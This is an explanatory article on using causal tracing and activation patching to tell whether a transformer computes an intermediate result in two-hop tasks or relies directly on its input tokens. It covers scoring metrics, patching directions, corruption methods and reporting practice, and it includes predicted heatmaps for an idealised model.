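# Using causal tracing and activation patching to tell intermediate results from direct reliance on input tokens in transformers

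## What an intermediate result is, and why patching is used to look for one

In activation patching, a researcher copies an internal value from one run of a neural network into another and records how the output changes. Causal tracing repeats this across the network's layers and input positions to find which internal values carry an effect to the answer. Researchers have used both methods to study how a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, arrives at answers that seem to need more than one step.

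*Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Barack's wife is born in ...", which a model should complete with "1964". The answer follows from the facts that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the intermediate result, a value that the task defines between input and answer, and her name appears in neither. A model could produce the same output by first working out that the sentence is about Michelle, or by having learned "1964" as the continuation of that particular string of words.

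Ordinary language makes the two hard to tell apart, partly because researchers rarely control what a large model met in training. So they train small transformers on artificial versions of the task. In the version that Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, use, the input is a row of three arbitrary symbols, or tokens, and the correct answer is

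$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$$

The functions f1 and f2 are randomly filled lookup tables, so there is no arithmetic pattern for the model to use. The intermediate result is b = f1(x1, x2). In the sentence about Barack, x1 is "Barack", x2 is "wife", b is Michelle, x3 is "born in" and t is 1964.

### Three explanations of a correct answer

In a model with an *abstracted representation*, an internal state encodes b in the same way whichever tokens produced it. For example, "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" both refer to Michelle, so both phrases produce the same state. Later layers combine that state with "born in" and need nothing else from the phrase.

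*Tokens carried together.* One state holds the identities of x1 and x2 side by side, or a code specific to their combination. This is not an intermediate result, because "Barack's wife" and "Malia's mother" still have different codes even though they refer to the same person, and the later layers have to map each code to the right year. It resembles one because the state contains everything the later layers need from x1 and x2.

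When the model reads the tokens separately, no state gathers x1 and x2 ahead of time. The position that produces the answer takes information from each token's own position and combines it. This is the clearest case of direct reliance on input tokens.

A model can mix these, and there are cases in between. Chang and colleagues also study a "non-tree" task, in which x2 affects the answer both through b and directly. In their trained model, states grouped by the pair (b, x2). This code is partway to b because it drops x1, but it still changes with x2 even when b stays the same, so it belongs with tokens carried together.

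Accuracy cannot show which explanation is right. At one stage of training, the model of Wang and colleagues answered over 99% of its training questions correctly but no more than 9.2% of new questions built from the same facts, so a model can answer almost perfectly by memorising whole questions. Accuracy on new combinations is better evidence, but it is also limited. Chang and colleagues trained a model to 96% accuracy on unseen combinations of the non-tree task and found no unified code for b inside it. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) had already observed, in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, that there is no formal relationship between success on a generalisation task and any particular internal structure.

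The difference affects how much a model has to store and how widely it can apply what it learns. Suppose a task has 50 possible tokens. The tables f1 and f2 have 2,500 entries each, so a model that goes through b can solve the task by storing 5,000 facts. A model that treats each of the 125,000 possible inputs as a separate case has to store an answer for every one, and it has no basis for answering an input it has never seen. A model with a shared code for Michelle can learn her birth year from one question and use it in every other question that leads to her. With codes keyed to (b, x2), what the model learns carries over from one x1 to another only when x2 stays the same.

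The code also affects whether a researcher can read b from the model. If the model always represents "Michelle" with the same code, a researcher who has found that code once can recognise it in any question. If the code varies with the surrounding tokens, a reading method that works in one context may fail in the next, and Chang and colleagues warn that standard methods would not reliably find the intermediate result in such a model.

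### The grid of states

To look for b, one needs to know where it could be. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describe the transformer as a grid of states. Let each token position be a column, running left to right, and each layer a row, running from bottom to top. A state is the vector that the model holds at one position after one layer. At the bottom of each column sits an embedding, a vector that stands for the token and its position. Every layer then adds two things to the state below it:

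$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

The left-hand side is the state at position i after layer l. On the right, a is the output of attention, which the layer computes from the states at positions 1 to i in the row below, and m is the output of a small feed-forward network, the MLP, which works within column i. Because each layer adds to what is already there, information can travel up a column as a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. Only attention moves information between columns, and it does so only rightward. The model computes its answer from the top state of the last column. An eight-layer model with three input tokens, the size used in both synthetic studies, has 24 states above the embeddings.

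It follows that b cannot exist at any position before x2. Everything in the "Barack" column depends only on "Barack" and the tokens before it, so replacing "wife" with "mother" leaves every number in that column unchanged. The column may well include facts about Barack, such as his wife's name, but nothing in it can identify Michelle as the person the question is about. b can first form in the x2 column, after at least one layer of attention has brought in information about x1, or it could form later, in the x3 column. If the answer depends on a state in the x2 column that already contains information about x1, the model has brought information about the two tokens together before the last column. If information from x1 goes straight to the last column, the model has not brought it together with x2 in the x2 column.

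The argument holds only if attention runs in one direction, as in GPT-style models. BERT, an older model that appears in some early patching work, attends in both directions, so any column can hold information about any token.

### Probes, the logit lens and the question of use

Researchers can examine the contents of a candidate location with a probe or the logit lens. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained to predict some property of the input from a state, in this case the value of b. If the probe does well on new examples, the state contains the information in a form that a simple function can extract. The logit lens requires no training. It passes a state from partway up the grid through the model's output step, the matrix that normally turns the top state into a score for every word in the vocabulary. If "Michelle" scores highest in the "wife" column at layer 5, the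 state presumably represents her. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies the lens to models that reason in internal states without writing out their steps, to check whether those states already hold the correct intermediate value of an iterated polynomial.

Neither method shows that the model uses the information. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this for probes with a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and its three internal cells compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output weights are 0, 1 and 0, so the output is the value of the middle cell. For the input 1, 2, 3, the cells hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe recovers i + j from the first cell without error, so a researcher might well conclude that the network adds i and j and then adds k to the result. But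 overwriting that cell with any other number leaves the output at 6. In a trained model, information that nothing downstream uses may be left over from earlier processing, a possibility that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, raises in its discussion of probes.

A negative reading is also weak evidence. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a successful probe is good evidence that information is present, but a failed one is poor evidence that it is absent, since another probe might have found it. The logit lens can miss information because it assumes that the middle layers encode it the same way the last layers do. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the lens fails to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two openly released language models, and even where it seems to work,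 features may be encoded differently from layer to layer. The lens can also entirely miss states like those Chang and colleagues found, which clustered neatly by b without lining up with the model's vocabulary.

### Where patching comes from

Overwriting a cell and watching the output settled the matter in the three-cell network. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this kind of test to language models from causal mediation analysis, a method for working out how a cause produces its effect. In their example, a drug gives patients headaches, and the patients take aspirin, which also affects their health. The total effect is the whole change from taking the drug. The indirect effect is the change that comes through the aspirin, which is the mediator. The direct effect is the change the drug would produce if aspirin-taking stayed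 as it was.

In a language model, an edit to the input plays the role of the drug, and an internal component plays the role of the aspirin. Vig and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the words "The nurse said that" and compared how likely it was to continue with "he" or "she". The model gave "she" a probability of about 22% and "he" about 3%. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", "he" rose to about 32% and "she" fell to about 2%. To measure the indirect effect of a neuron, they kept "nurse" in the sentence and set only that neuron to its value from the "man" run. Researchers can do this because they can run the same sentence repeatedly with any change, while a doctor cannot observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

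In the same year Geiger, Richardson and Potts tested whether a state plays the same role as a specific variable in an algorithm. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "Dance" entails "move", but negation reverses this, so "not move" entails "not dance". A simple algorithm works out the relation between the two words, stores it, and reverses it if the sentences contain "not". The researchers copied a vector from BERT's run on one sentence pair into its run on another, which they called an interchange intervention. They then checked whether BERT's verdict changed exactly when swapping the stored relation would change the algorithm's verdict. After about seven million interventions at one location, they had found several groups of examples on which BERT and the algorithm always agreed. The largest contained 98 of the 2,678 examples, far more than chance would give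 but still a small part of the data.

The later paper by Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrates the logic with addition. Suppose a network sums three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it first computes x + y and stores the result in a certain state. The network returns 6 for the inputs 1, 2, 3. If we then replace that state with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6, the hypothesis predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Checking for a number predicted in advance is a more demanding test than checking for any change in the output. But passing it doesn't show that the state holds the sum, because the network would also return 12 if the copied state held 4 and 5 separately and a later layer added them.

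Meng and colleagues applied the idea to every layer and token position, and called it causal tracing. They first ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct next word is "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, which made the correct answer less likely. Finally, they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the state at one layer and position to its value from the original run, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" this recovered. The scores form a heatmap with one cell per state.

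Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that "activation patching" can also cover setting an activation to zero or adding noise to it, while "interchange intervention" refers only to replacing it with its value from a run on another input. Their benchmark has one track for finding the components that matter to a task and another for finding the variables of an algorithm inside the model. As the addition example suggests, a method can do well at finding the components without identifying the variables.

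In mediation analysis, a "direct effect" is the part of an effect that bypasses the chosen state by any route, so finding one does not show that the model relies directly on the input tokens. Suppose a model computes Michelle in the "wife" column and copies that result to the last column by layer 4. A researcher who picks the "wife" state at layer 6 as the mediator will find a large direct effect and almost no indirect effect, even though the model used the intermediate result. A large indirect effect does not show that the model computed an intermediate result either, because a state that carries both "Barack" and "wife" but not Michelle can have an indirect effect as large as the total effect.

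## Producing the heatmap: runs, scores and settings

A heatmap starts from two inputs that differ in one or more tokens. For the two-hop task, these could be (x1, x2, x3), whose correct answer is t, and the same input with a different x2, whose correct answer is t*. The model processes the original input in the clean run and the altered input in the corrupted run. In a patched run, the model processes one of the two inputs, and a researcher replaces one of its states with the corresponding state from the other input's run. Each patched run gives one number, for one layer and one token position.

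The procedure is the same whichever input the state is copied from. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses "source" for the input that supplies the state and "destination" for the input that receives it.

1. Choose a pair of inputs with the same number of tokens, and check that the model answers both correctly.
2. Run the model on the source and save the state at every layer and position.
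3. Run the model on the destination and save its output.
4. Run the destination again up to layer l, and overwrite the state at position i with the saved one.
5. Let the remaining layers compute as usual. The new state feeds everything above it in its own column, and attention carries its effects into later columns.
6. Score how far the answer moved.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 for every layer and position, then average each cell over many pairs.

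In pseudocode:

```
for source, destination in pairs:
    src_states, src_out = run(source)      # save every state
    dst_out = run(destination)
    for layer in layers:
        for pos in positions:
            out = run(destination,
                      overwrite state[layer, pos]
                      with src_states[layer, pos])
            total[layer, pos] += score(out, src_out, dst_out)
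heatmap = total / number of pairs
```

For an eight-layer model with three input tokens, this means 24 patched runs per pair. GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so a ten-token prompt takes 480 runs. Researchers with larger models often patch only part of the grid. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), which examines how language models recover from damaged prompts, patches only every fifth layer plus the second-to-last, and replaces all the altered positions at once.

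Some cells have scores that are known in advance, which makes them a good test of the code. Suppose the two inputs differ only in x2. The states in the x1 column are then identical in both runs, so patching them does nothing. Patching the embedding at the bottom of the x2 column makes the destination run identical to the source run, so the answer must switch completely. Patching the top of the last column must also switch it completely, because the model computes its answer from that state alone. Models differ in the layer at which the effect leaves the x2 column and in the columns it passes through on the way to the last one.

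### Three ways to score a patch

The simplest score is a difference in probability. Meng and colleagues restored clean states in a corrupted run and defined

$$\text{total effect} = p_{\text{clean}}(t) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(t)$$

$$\text{indirect effect} = p_{\text{patched}}(t) - p_{\text{corrupted}}(t)$$

They used 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL could complete correctly, and corrupted each subject with ten samples of noise, whose standard deviation was three times that of the model's token embeddings. The average probability of the right answer fell from 27.0% to 8.47%, and they report an average total effect of 18.6%. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 in the column of the subject's last token, had an average indirect effect of 8.7%. One vector thus brought back nearly half of what the noise had removed. (Their appendix gives the probability after restoring this state as 15.0%,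 which would make the effect about 6.5 points, so the two figures do not agree.)

Averages like these hide differences between prompts. When Meng and colleagues picked the best layer in that column separately for each prompt, the probability rose to 19.5%. In some prompts, the decisive state was in another column. For "Windows Media Player", it was at "Windows", and the last words of the name hardly mattered.

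A raw difference is hard to compare across models, because 8.7 points is a lot when the total effect is 18.6 and little when it is 95. Many researchers therefore divide by the total effect. For a patch that copies a corrupted state into the clean run, the normalised score is

$$\frac{p_{\text{patched}}(t^*) - p_{\text{clean}}(t^*)}{p_{\text{corrupted}}(t^*) - p_{\text{clean}}(t^*)}$$

Suppose the model gives the alternative answer t* a probability of 0.02 in the clean run and 0.98 in the corrupted run, and the patch raises it to 0.74. The score is 0.72 / 0.96 = 0.75, so the patch alone had three quarters of the effect of changing the input. A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it had the full effect. Scores can also go below 0 or above 1. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses a normalised score for every layer and token position to study how models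 count letters. Its prompts include "The number of a's in apple is" and a version that asks about another letter or word.

A small denominator can inflate a patch's score. If the corrupted run raises the probability of t* only from 0.02 to 0.06, a patch that adds 0.02 scores 0.5, and a few pairs like that can distort an average. Dropping pairs that the model gets wrong removes most of them. The denominator can also change the shape of the heatmap. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan scored patches in arithmetic problems partly by the change in probability divided by the corrupted run's probability of the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda (2023) computed this score in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, they found an extremely sharp peak. They attributed it to the denominator, which is usually tiny when the corrupted prompt contains different numbers and so magnifies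 every gap between layers.

Researchers can also count. For each cell, they take the share of examples in which the patch changes the model's top prediction:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{top}(\text{patched run}_n) \neq \text{top}(\text{unpatched run}_n)\right]$$

The bracket is 1 when the top predictions differ and 0 when they agree. This is easy to read, but it counts any change, including a change to an unrelated token because the patch damaged the model, so it helps to report separately how often the new prediction is t*. If a patch changes the prediction in 130 of 200 examples (65%) but gives t* in only 90 (45%), the 45% is the figure to cite as evidence that the state carried the alternative answer.

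### Probability and logit difference

Before a model outputs probabilities it gives each word in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. The logit difference d is the logit of t minus the logit of t*. If those two answers are the only serious candidates, the probability of t is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Logit differences of −6, −2 and 2 then correspond to probabilities of about 0.002, 0.12 and 0.88. Each step is 4 logits, but the first raises the probability by about 0.12 and the second by about 0.76.

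The choice of score can change which states a map picks out. Suppose d is −6 in the corrupted run and 2 in the clean run, and the model relies on two states, each of which adds 4 when restored. On a normalised logit scale, each state scores 0.5, which fairly describes its share. On a normalised probability scale, each scores only 0.13, because raising d from −6 to −2 barely increases the probability. Counting changed predictions gives each state a score of zero, because the model still prefers t* when d is −2.

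Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several scores and trusting the logit difference most when the scores conflict. They favor it because the residual stream is a running sum and the output step is close to linear, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to the logit difference. The resulting change in probability depends on what the other components have added.

The logit difference has its own weakness, because it can rise when t becomes more likely or when t* becomes less likely. In a corrupted run, the model usually gives t* a high probability. A patch that only scrambled the computation would make the answers more equally likely and raise d from, say, −6 to 0. If d is 6 in the clean run, the patch scores 0.5 without restoring any information about t. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the two answers individually, which exposes such cases.

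Zhang and Nanda measured how much the choice of score matters. They restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL at every token position of factual prompts, then divided the summed effects at the subject's last token by those at its middle tokens. When they corrupted the prompt by replacing the subject, the ratio was 4.33 by probability and 1.22 by logit difference. When they added noise to the subject's embeddings instead, it was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so whether the last token or the middle tokens had the larger summed effect depended on the score.

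Probability also cannot fall below zero, which can hide components that push against the right answer. Zhang and Nanda show this with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which GPT-2 small should complete with "Mary". Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues had earlier identified the attention heads (the parallel units that make up each attention layer) involved in this task, including two that work against the right answer. In the corrupted run, "Mary" had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. A harmful head was detected only if its score was at least two standard deviations below the mean, a threshold of about −0.027. One of the two harmful heads scored −0.022 and was missed, but measuring the logit difference instead revealed it.

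### Denoising and noising

Denoising means patching a clean state into the corrupted run to test whether that state is enough to restore the original answer. Noising means patching a corrupted state into the clean run to test whether the model needed the clean state. The two tests can give opposite results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with two small circuits.

In each circuit, components A and B feed a third component, C, which produces the answer. The first circuit works only if both A and B are intact, while the second works if at least one of them is.

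| What C needs | Restore A alone in the corrupted run (denoising) | Corrupt A alone in the clean run (noising) |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | No effect, because B is still corrupted | The answer breaks |
| Either A or B | The answer returns | No effect, because B still works |

The same holds for B. Denoising therefore misses A and B when the model needs both, and noising misses them when either is enough. Both directions find C. A dark cell in a map made with only one direction could mean that the state is irrelevant or that it is one of two states that matter together.

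Real transformers contain both arrangements. A later attention head may need both an earlier head and something else. A model may also have backup heads, which take over when another head fails. Heimersheim and Nanda note that these backups usually replace only part of the lost effect, about 70% in one study, so noising tends to understate the original head's effect without hiding it completely.

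They also give the example of a hypothetical model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" into the "Peace" column, and a neuron there responds to the combination. The corrupted input replaces both words with random ones. Noising shows that the answer depends on both embeddings, the head and the neuron. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring "Nobel" without "Peace", or the reverse, leaves half of the combination missing.

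Restoring the neuron works because its clean value was computed from clean inputs, and the same is true of every state restored in a denoising map. A layer 8 state from the clean run already reflects the computation in the first eight layers, so it can restore the answer even though the patched run still holds corrupted values at every earlier layer. A bright cell shows that the later layers can produce the answer from the restored state, but it doesn't show which earlier steps produced that state.

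When both inputs are ordinary members of the same task, the distinction between denoising and noising is partly a matter of convention. Copying a state from input X into input Y is denoising if X counts as the original and noising if Y does. If a researcher treats each input in every pair as the original in turn, and always scores movement towards the answer of the input the state came from, denoising and noising give the same average heatmap. The distinction is real when the corrupted input lacks something that the clean one has, as it does when the corruption uses noise or random words.

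Libraries now offer both modes. *reward-lens* (2026) is a toolkit for reward models, which give an answer a single score for quality instead of predicting the next word. It takes a preferred and a rejected answer as the clean and corrupted inputs, and uses noising by default. A normalised effect of 1.0 means that the patch removes the model's preference entirely. For cases where no second input is available, the toolkit also offers zero ablation, which sets a component to zero, with a warning that this can push the model into states that never occur in normal use.

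### Noise or replacement tokens

A researcher can corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to some embeddings, as Meng and colleagues did, or by replacing tokens, for instance changing "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in". Noise is convenient because it needs no second prompt, but it only lowers the model's confidence in the original answer, t, and provides no alternative answer, t*. Replacement does provide one, here "Rome", so the researcher can judge a patch by whether it produces that answer.

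The choice between noise and replacement also affects where the peaks appear. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts, each pair matched in token count, and used each prompt once as the clean input and once as the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 49.0%. They then restored MLP outputs at the subject's last token, five neighbouring layers at a time. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but with replacement the peak almost disappeared, whether they scored by probability or by logit difference. Across the window sizes they tried, noise gave a peak two to five times as high as replacement did.

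Their arithmetic experiments suggest that noise doesn't consistently exaggerate peaks. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave a peak up to four times as sharp as noise did for addition and subtraction. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same result.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise does more than remove information, disrupting the model because such embeddings never occurred in training. They looked for signs of this in the "John and Mary" sentences. Certain heads in GPT-2 small, called name movers, attend to the name the model is about to output and copy it. Over 500 clean prompts, their attention to "Mary" averaged 0.58. When the second "John" was replaced with "Mary", making "John" the right answer, the heads showed the same pattern with the names swapped. When Zhang and Nanda instead added noise to the second "John", the heads divided their attention,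 with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other.

Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean outputs of an earlier group of heads, which normally steer the name movers. With token replacement, this brought the normalised logit difference back to 1.04, a full recovery, but with noise it reached only 0.49. Something else in the noisy run was still interfering, and restoring these heads could not correct it, so they would look about half as important as they are. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that earlier noise-based results are illusory. They recommend replacement wherever suitable tokens exist, and noise as a fallback.

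The amount of noise matters too. Meng and colleagues found that noise of one standard deviation, instead of three, barely lowered the probability of the right answer, so there was almost no effect to trace. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noise slightly below the original level can let the model recover the answer by itself. Replacing tokens requires no noise level, but the choice of which tokens to replace matters just as much.

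Replacement is also better than noise for studying intermediate results, because a researcher can pick a replacement that changes b to a known value and then check whether the model gives the answer that follows from it. Noise on x1 can show that the model depends on x1, but it can't set b to a chosen value.

### Whole states, attention outputs and MLP outputs

The patches described so far replace the whole state, which is the column's running sum up to that layer. Patching one attention or MLP output replaces only a single term of that sum. A bright cell at layer 6 in a map of whole states therefore means that the relevant information is in the column by layer 6, but an earlier layer may have put it there. Maps of attention and MLP outputs help to find out which layer did.

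Attention outputs and MLP outputs can matter at different depths. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), which studies how a model chooses between sooner and later rewards, locates the important attention outputs in layers 21 to 24 and the important MLP outputs in layers 31 to 35. An attention map is particularly useful for a multi-step task because only attention can move information about x1 into the column of x2. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with whole states and moving to finer parts once the map has narrowed the search.

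Meng and colleagues used such heatmaps to argue for an account of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts. Restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token had an average indirect effect of up to 6.6%, compared with 1.6% for attention outputs. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" then tested whether a restored state's effect depended on the MLPs. The experiment restored a clean state at the subject's last token as before, but held the MLPs at that token to their outputs from the corrupted run. If a restored state still had its effect, it didn't depend on those MLPs. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed in the same way produced no such change. This is consistent with the early states containing the subject's name and the middle MLPs turning it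 into something the later layers can use.

They concluded from this that the middle MLPs store facts. Each MLP takes in a vector that encodes the subject and adds some of the subject's memorised properties, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the last position. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact, and chose a single layer to edit. Other researchers have since disputed how much the maps show about where facts are stored.

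### How windows of layers raise a peak

Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect, so Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten consecutive MLP layers at a time and plotted each result at a layer near the middle of the group. The highest MLP value appears at layer 17 but comes from restoring layers 13 to 22 together, so readers can easily mistake it for the effect of layer 17 alone.

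Zhang and Nanda checked how much of the peak came from restoring layers jointly. They patched each MLP by itself and added up the effects of the layers in each window. If the layers contributed independently, this sum should match the effect of patching the whole window at once. Corrupting the input with noise and scoring by probability, as in the original experiment, they found that the joint patch gave a peak 1.40 times the sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching one layer at a time gave only a weak peak at layer 15.

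They offer two possible reasons. Restoring several layers together may block corrupted information that would otherwise enter between them. The layers may also perform a computation together that none can do alone.

The probability scale can add to the effect. If the logit difference starts at −6 and patching either of two layers raises it by 4, each patch alone adds 0.12 to the probability, for a sum of 0.23. Patching both adds 0.88, even though the layers don't interact. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Nanda typically found an excess of at least 20% across their combinations of window size, score and corruption method.

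They advise patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. It also makes sense to attribute a window's result to the whole window. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) do this for GPT-J in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. They repeat the test with MLPs held fixed, observe that the MLPs matter little after layer 8, and treat layers 3 to 8 as jointly responsible.

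Windows are less necessary for whole-state maps, because each state already contains the contributions of all the layers below it. For the same reason, cell values in a whole-state map aren't directly comparable to those in an MLP map.

### Lining up the tokens

Patching by position assumes that each position plays the same role in both prompts. If one name takes two tokens and the other takes three, every later token shifts by one, and copying position 5 may put the state for "is" where the other prompt has the last token of a name. The output will probably change because of this mismatch rather than the information being tested.

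Counting words is not enough to prevent this. "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" has eight words and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of" has seven, but Zhang and Nanda could pair them because GPT-2 splits them into the same number of tokens. Even when the token counts match, the last token of each name may fall in a different column, so its position is worth checking. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* tests four kinds of damage to a prompt, but uses patching only for replaced words and misspellings. The other two kinds, dropped words and added distracting words, change the prompt's length. For the examples it does patch, it compares the prompts token by token and excludes any pair whose lengths differ.

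Models that write out their reasoning pose a similar problem because the length of the reasoning can vary. *Temporal Preference Concepts* keeps the positions stable by using a version of Qwen3-4B that never produces a reasoning block.

Token positions are much easier to align across prompts in synthetic tasks. Chang and colleagues add a new token to the vocabulary for each symbol, so any symbol can replace any other without shifting the other tokens, and column 2 always holds x2. When natural prompts differ in length, researchers have to average over roles such as "last token of the subject", which may mix columns with different functions.

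### Settings to report

Two heatmaps of the same model can differ because of any of the choices above, so a published map should come with the following.

- The model, the training checkpoint if there are several, and how the layers are numbered. Meng and colleagues and Zhang and Nanda both count from 0, so their "layer 15" is the sixteenth.
- The number of input pairs and how the researchers selected them, including how often the model answers both inputs correctly and how many pairs they excluded for unequal length.
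- Which tokens differ between the two inputs, and whether by replacement or noise. For noise, the standard deviation and the number of samples per prompt.
- The direction of patching, in words as well as by name. "Causal tracing" sometimes means patching with noise and sometimes denoising in general.
- What each patch replaces: a whole state, an attention output or an MLP output, at one position or several, in one layer or a window. For a window, its size and the layer at which the result appears in the plot.
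- The formula for the score, with the average values in the clean and corrupted runs. For a normalised score, whether the researchers divided before or after averaging, because the results can differ.
- At least one other score, preferably including the logit difference and the separate logits of t and t*.
- A confidence interval for the cells on which the argument rests, calculated over input pairs. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tests whether models choose a rhyme in advance, by swapping the last word of a line and patching its state. It has five pairs with 20 samples each, and its intervals allow for the fact that samples from the same pair are not independent. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the peak effect is 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.25 to 0.72.
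- Some maps for individual pairs beside the average, since two groups of examples that use different columns can produce an average map that fits neither.

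## Which tokens to change, and what each explanation predicts

Patching can only reveal information that differs between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, pairing the prompt "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" identifies the states that relate to the landmark. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" identifies the states that determine which fact about the Colosseum the model recalls. If one prompt names Angela Merkel as a country's leader and the other names Joe Biden, patching will miss any component that responds only to the topic of political leaders, because both prompts share that topic.

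In the two-hop task, changing x3 alone reveals nothing about b, which has the same value in both runs. A researcher looking for b has to change x1 or x2, and three changes are useful:

- x1 only, so that b changes
- x1 and x2 together, so that b changes
- x1 and x2 together, with b kept the same

For the prompt "Barack's wife is born in", whose answer is 1964, the corrupted inputs could begin with "George's wife", "George's mother" and "Malia's mother". George W. Bush's wife, Laura, was born in 1946, and his mother, Barbara, was born in 1925. Malia's mother is Barack's wife, Michelle, so the answer is still 1964.

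The maps that follow are an original derivation, worked out by hand for an idealised model. They are predictions, and no experiment produced them.

### An idealised model with four layers

Suppose a transformer has four layers and three columns, and information moves between columns only in layers 2 and 4.

If the model computes b as an intermediate result, attention in layer 2 brings x1 into the x2 column, and the MLP there looks up b. In layer 4, the last column reads b and combines it with x3 to produce t.

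If the model carries the tokens together, information moves between the same columns in the same layers, but layer 2 stores the identities of x1 and x2 without combining them. In layer 4, the last column reads both and computes t from them and x3.

If the model reads the tokens separately, no information moves between columns in layer 2, and in layer 4 the last column takes x1 from the x1 column and x2 from the x2 column.

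Attention in each layer uses the previous layer's output, so patching the x1 position after layer 1 can affect attention in layer 2, but patching it after layer 2 cannot.

To simplify the derivation, we assume that the model answers every input correctly and with full confidence. We also assume that later layers use only the information described above, so a model with an abstracted b ignores the identity of x2, even though it may remain in x2's column after layer 2. Lastly, we assume that a mixed pair, such as the new x1 with the old x2, leads to an answer different from both t and t*. In a task with 50 tokens and random tables, a mixed pair would give any particular answer about 4% of the time, because it can produce the same b or reach the same answer from a different b. The tables below round this to 0.

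Every patch copies a corrupted state into the clean run. One score is the normalised gain of the alternative answer t*. The other is the loss of the original answer:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{p_{\text{clean}}(t) - p_{\text{patched}}(t)}{p_{\text{clean}}(t)}$$

In the idealised model both scores are either 0 (dark) or 1 (bright). Each group of three digits in the tables gives the x1, x2 and last columns, in that order.

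### Changing x1 alone

With only x1 changed, the predicted gain of the alternative answer is:

| After layer | Abstracted b | Tokens carried together | Tokens read separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 3 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 2 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 0 (embeddings) | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |

If the model computes an abstracted b, the effect starts in the x1 column, moves to the x2 column at layer 2 and reaches the last column at layer 4. Because the token at x2 is the same in both runs, patching the x2 column can only have an effect if information about x1 has reached it. If the model reads the tokens separately, no information about x1 enters the x2 column, and the effect stays in the x1 column until it moves to the last column.

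Changing x1 alone is therefore the cleanest way to test whether the model combines the two tokens before the last column. Because only one token differs, a patch also can't mix old and new tokens into a combination found in neither the clean input nor the corrupted one.

Replacing all three states in a row at once would make everything above it match the corrupted run, so the model would give the new answer. If the information follows a single route, as it does here, each row has exactly one bright cell. If a row of a real map is dark in every column, the information may be spread over two or more columns, which a researcher can test by patching those columns together.

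The last column could also read the two tokens in different layers. If it read x1 in layer 2 and x2 in layer 4, the bright cells would jump from the x1 column to the last column at layer 2, and the x2 column would still be dark throughout. A model could also send some of the information about x1 through the x2 column and some directly. Columns on both routes would then have intermediate scores in the same row.

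*When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) uses a change of this kind in a transformer that runs the same layers several times. The inputs are chains of ten facts, each ending at the entity where the next one starts. The source chain has a different starting entity but the same remaining relations, so it leads to a different endpoint. Patching at one relation's position produced that endpoint in 79–97% of cases. The patch replaced only the part of the state that a probe had linked to the entity, so this is a narrower test than replacing the whole state.

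Changing x2 alone is much less useful, because the x2 column is then bright from the embeddings up to layer 3 under all three explanations. Its upper cells might hold b, both x1 and x2, or just x2, which the last column reads later. In each case, patching them would produce the new answer.

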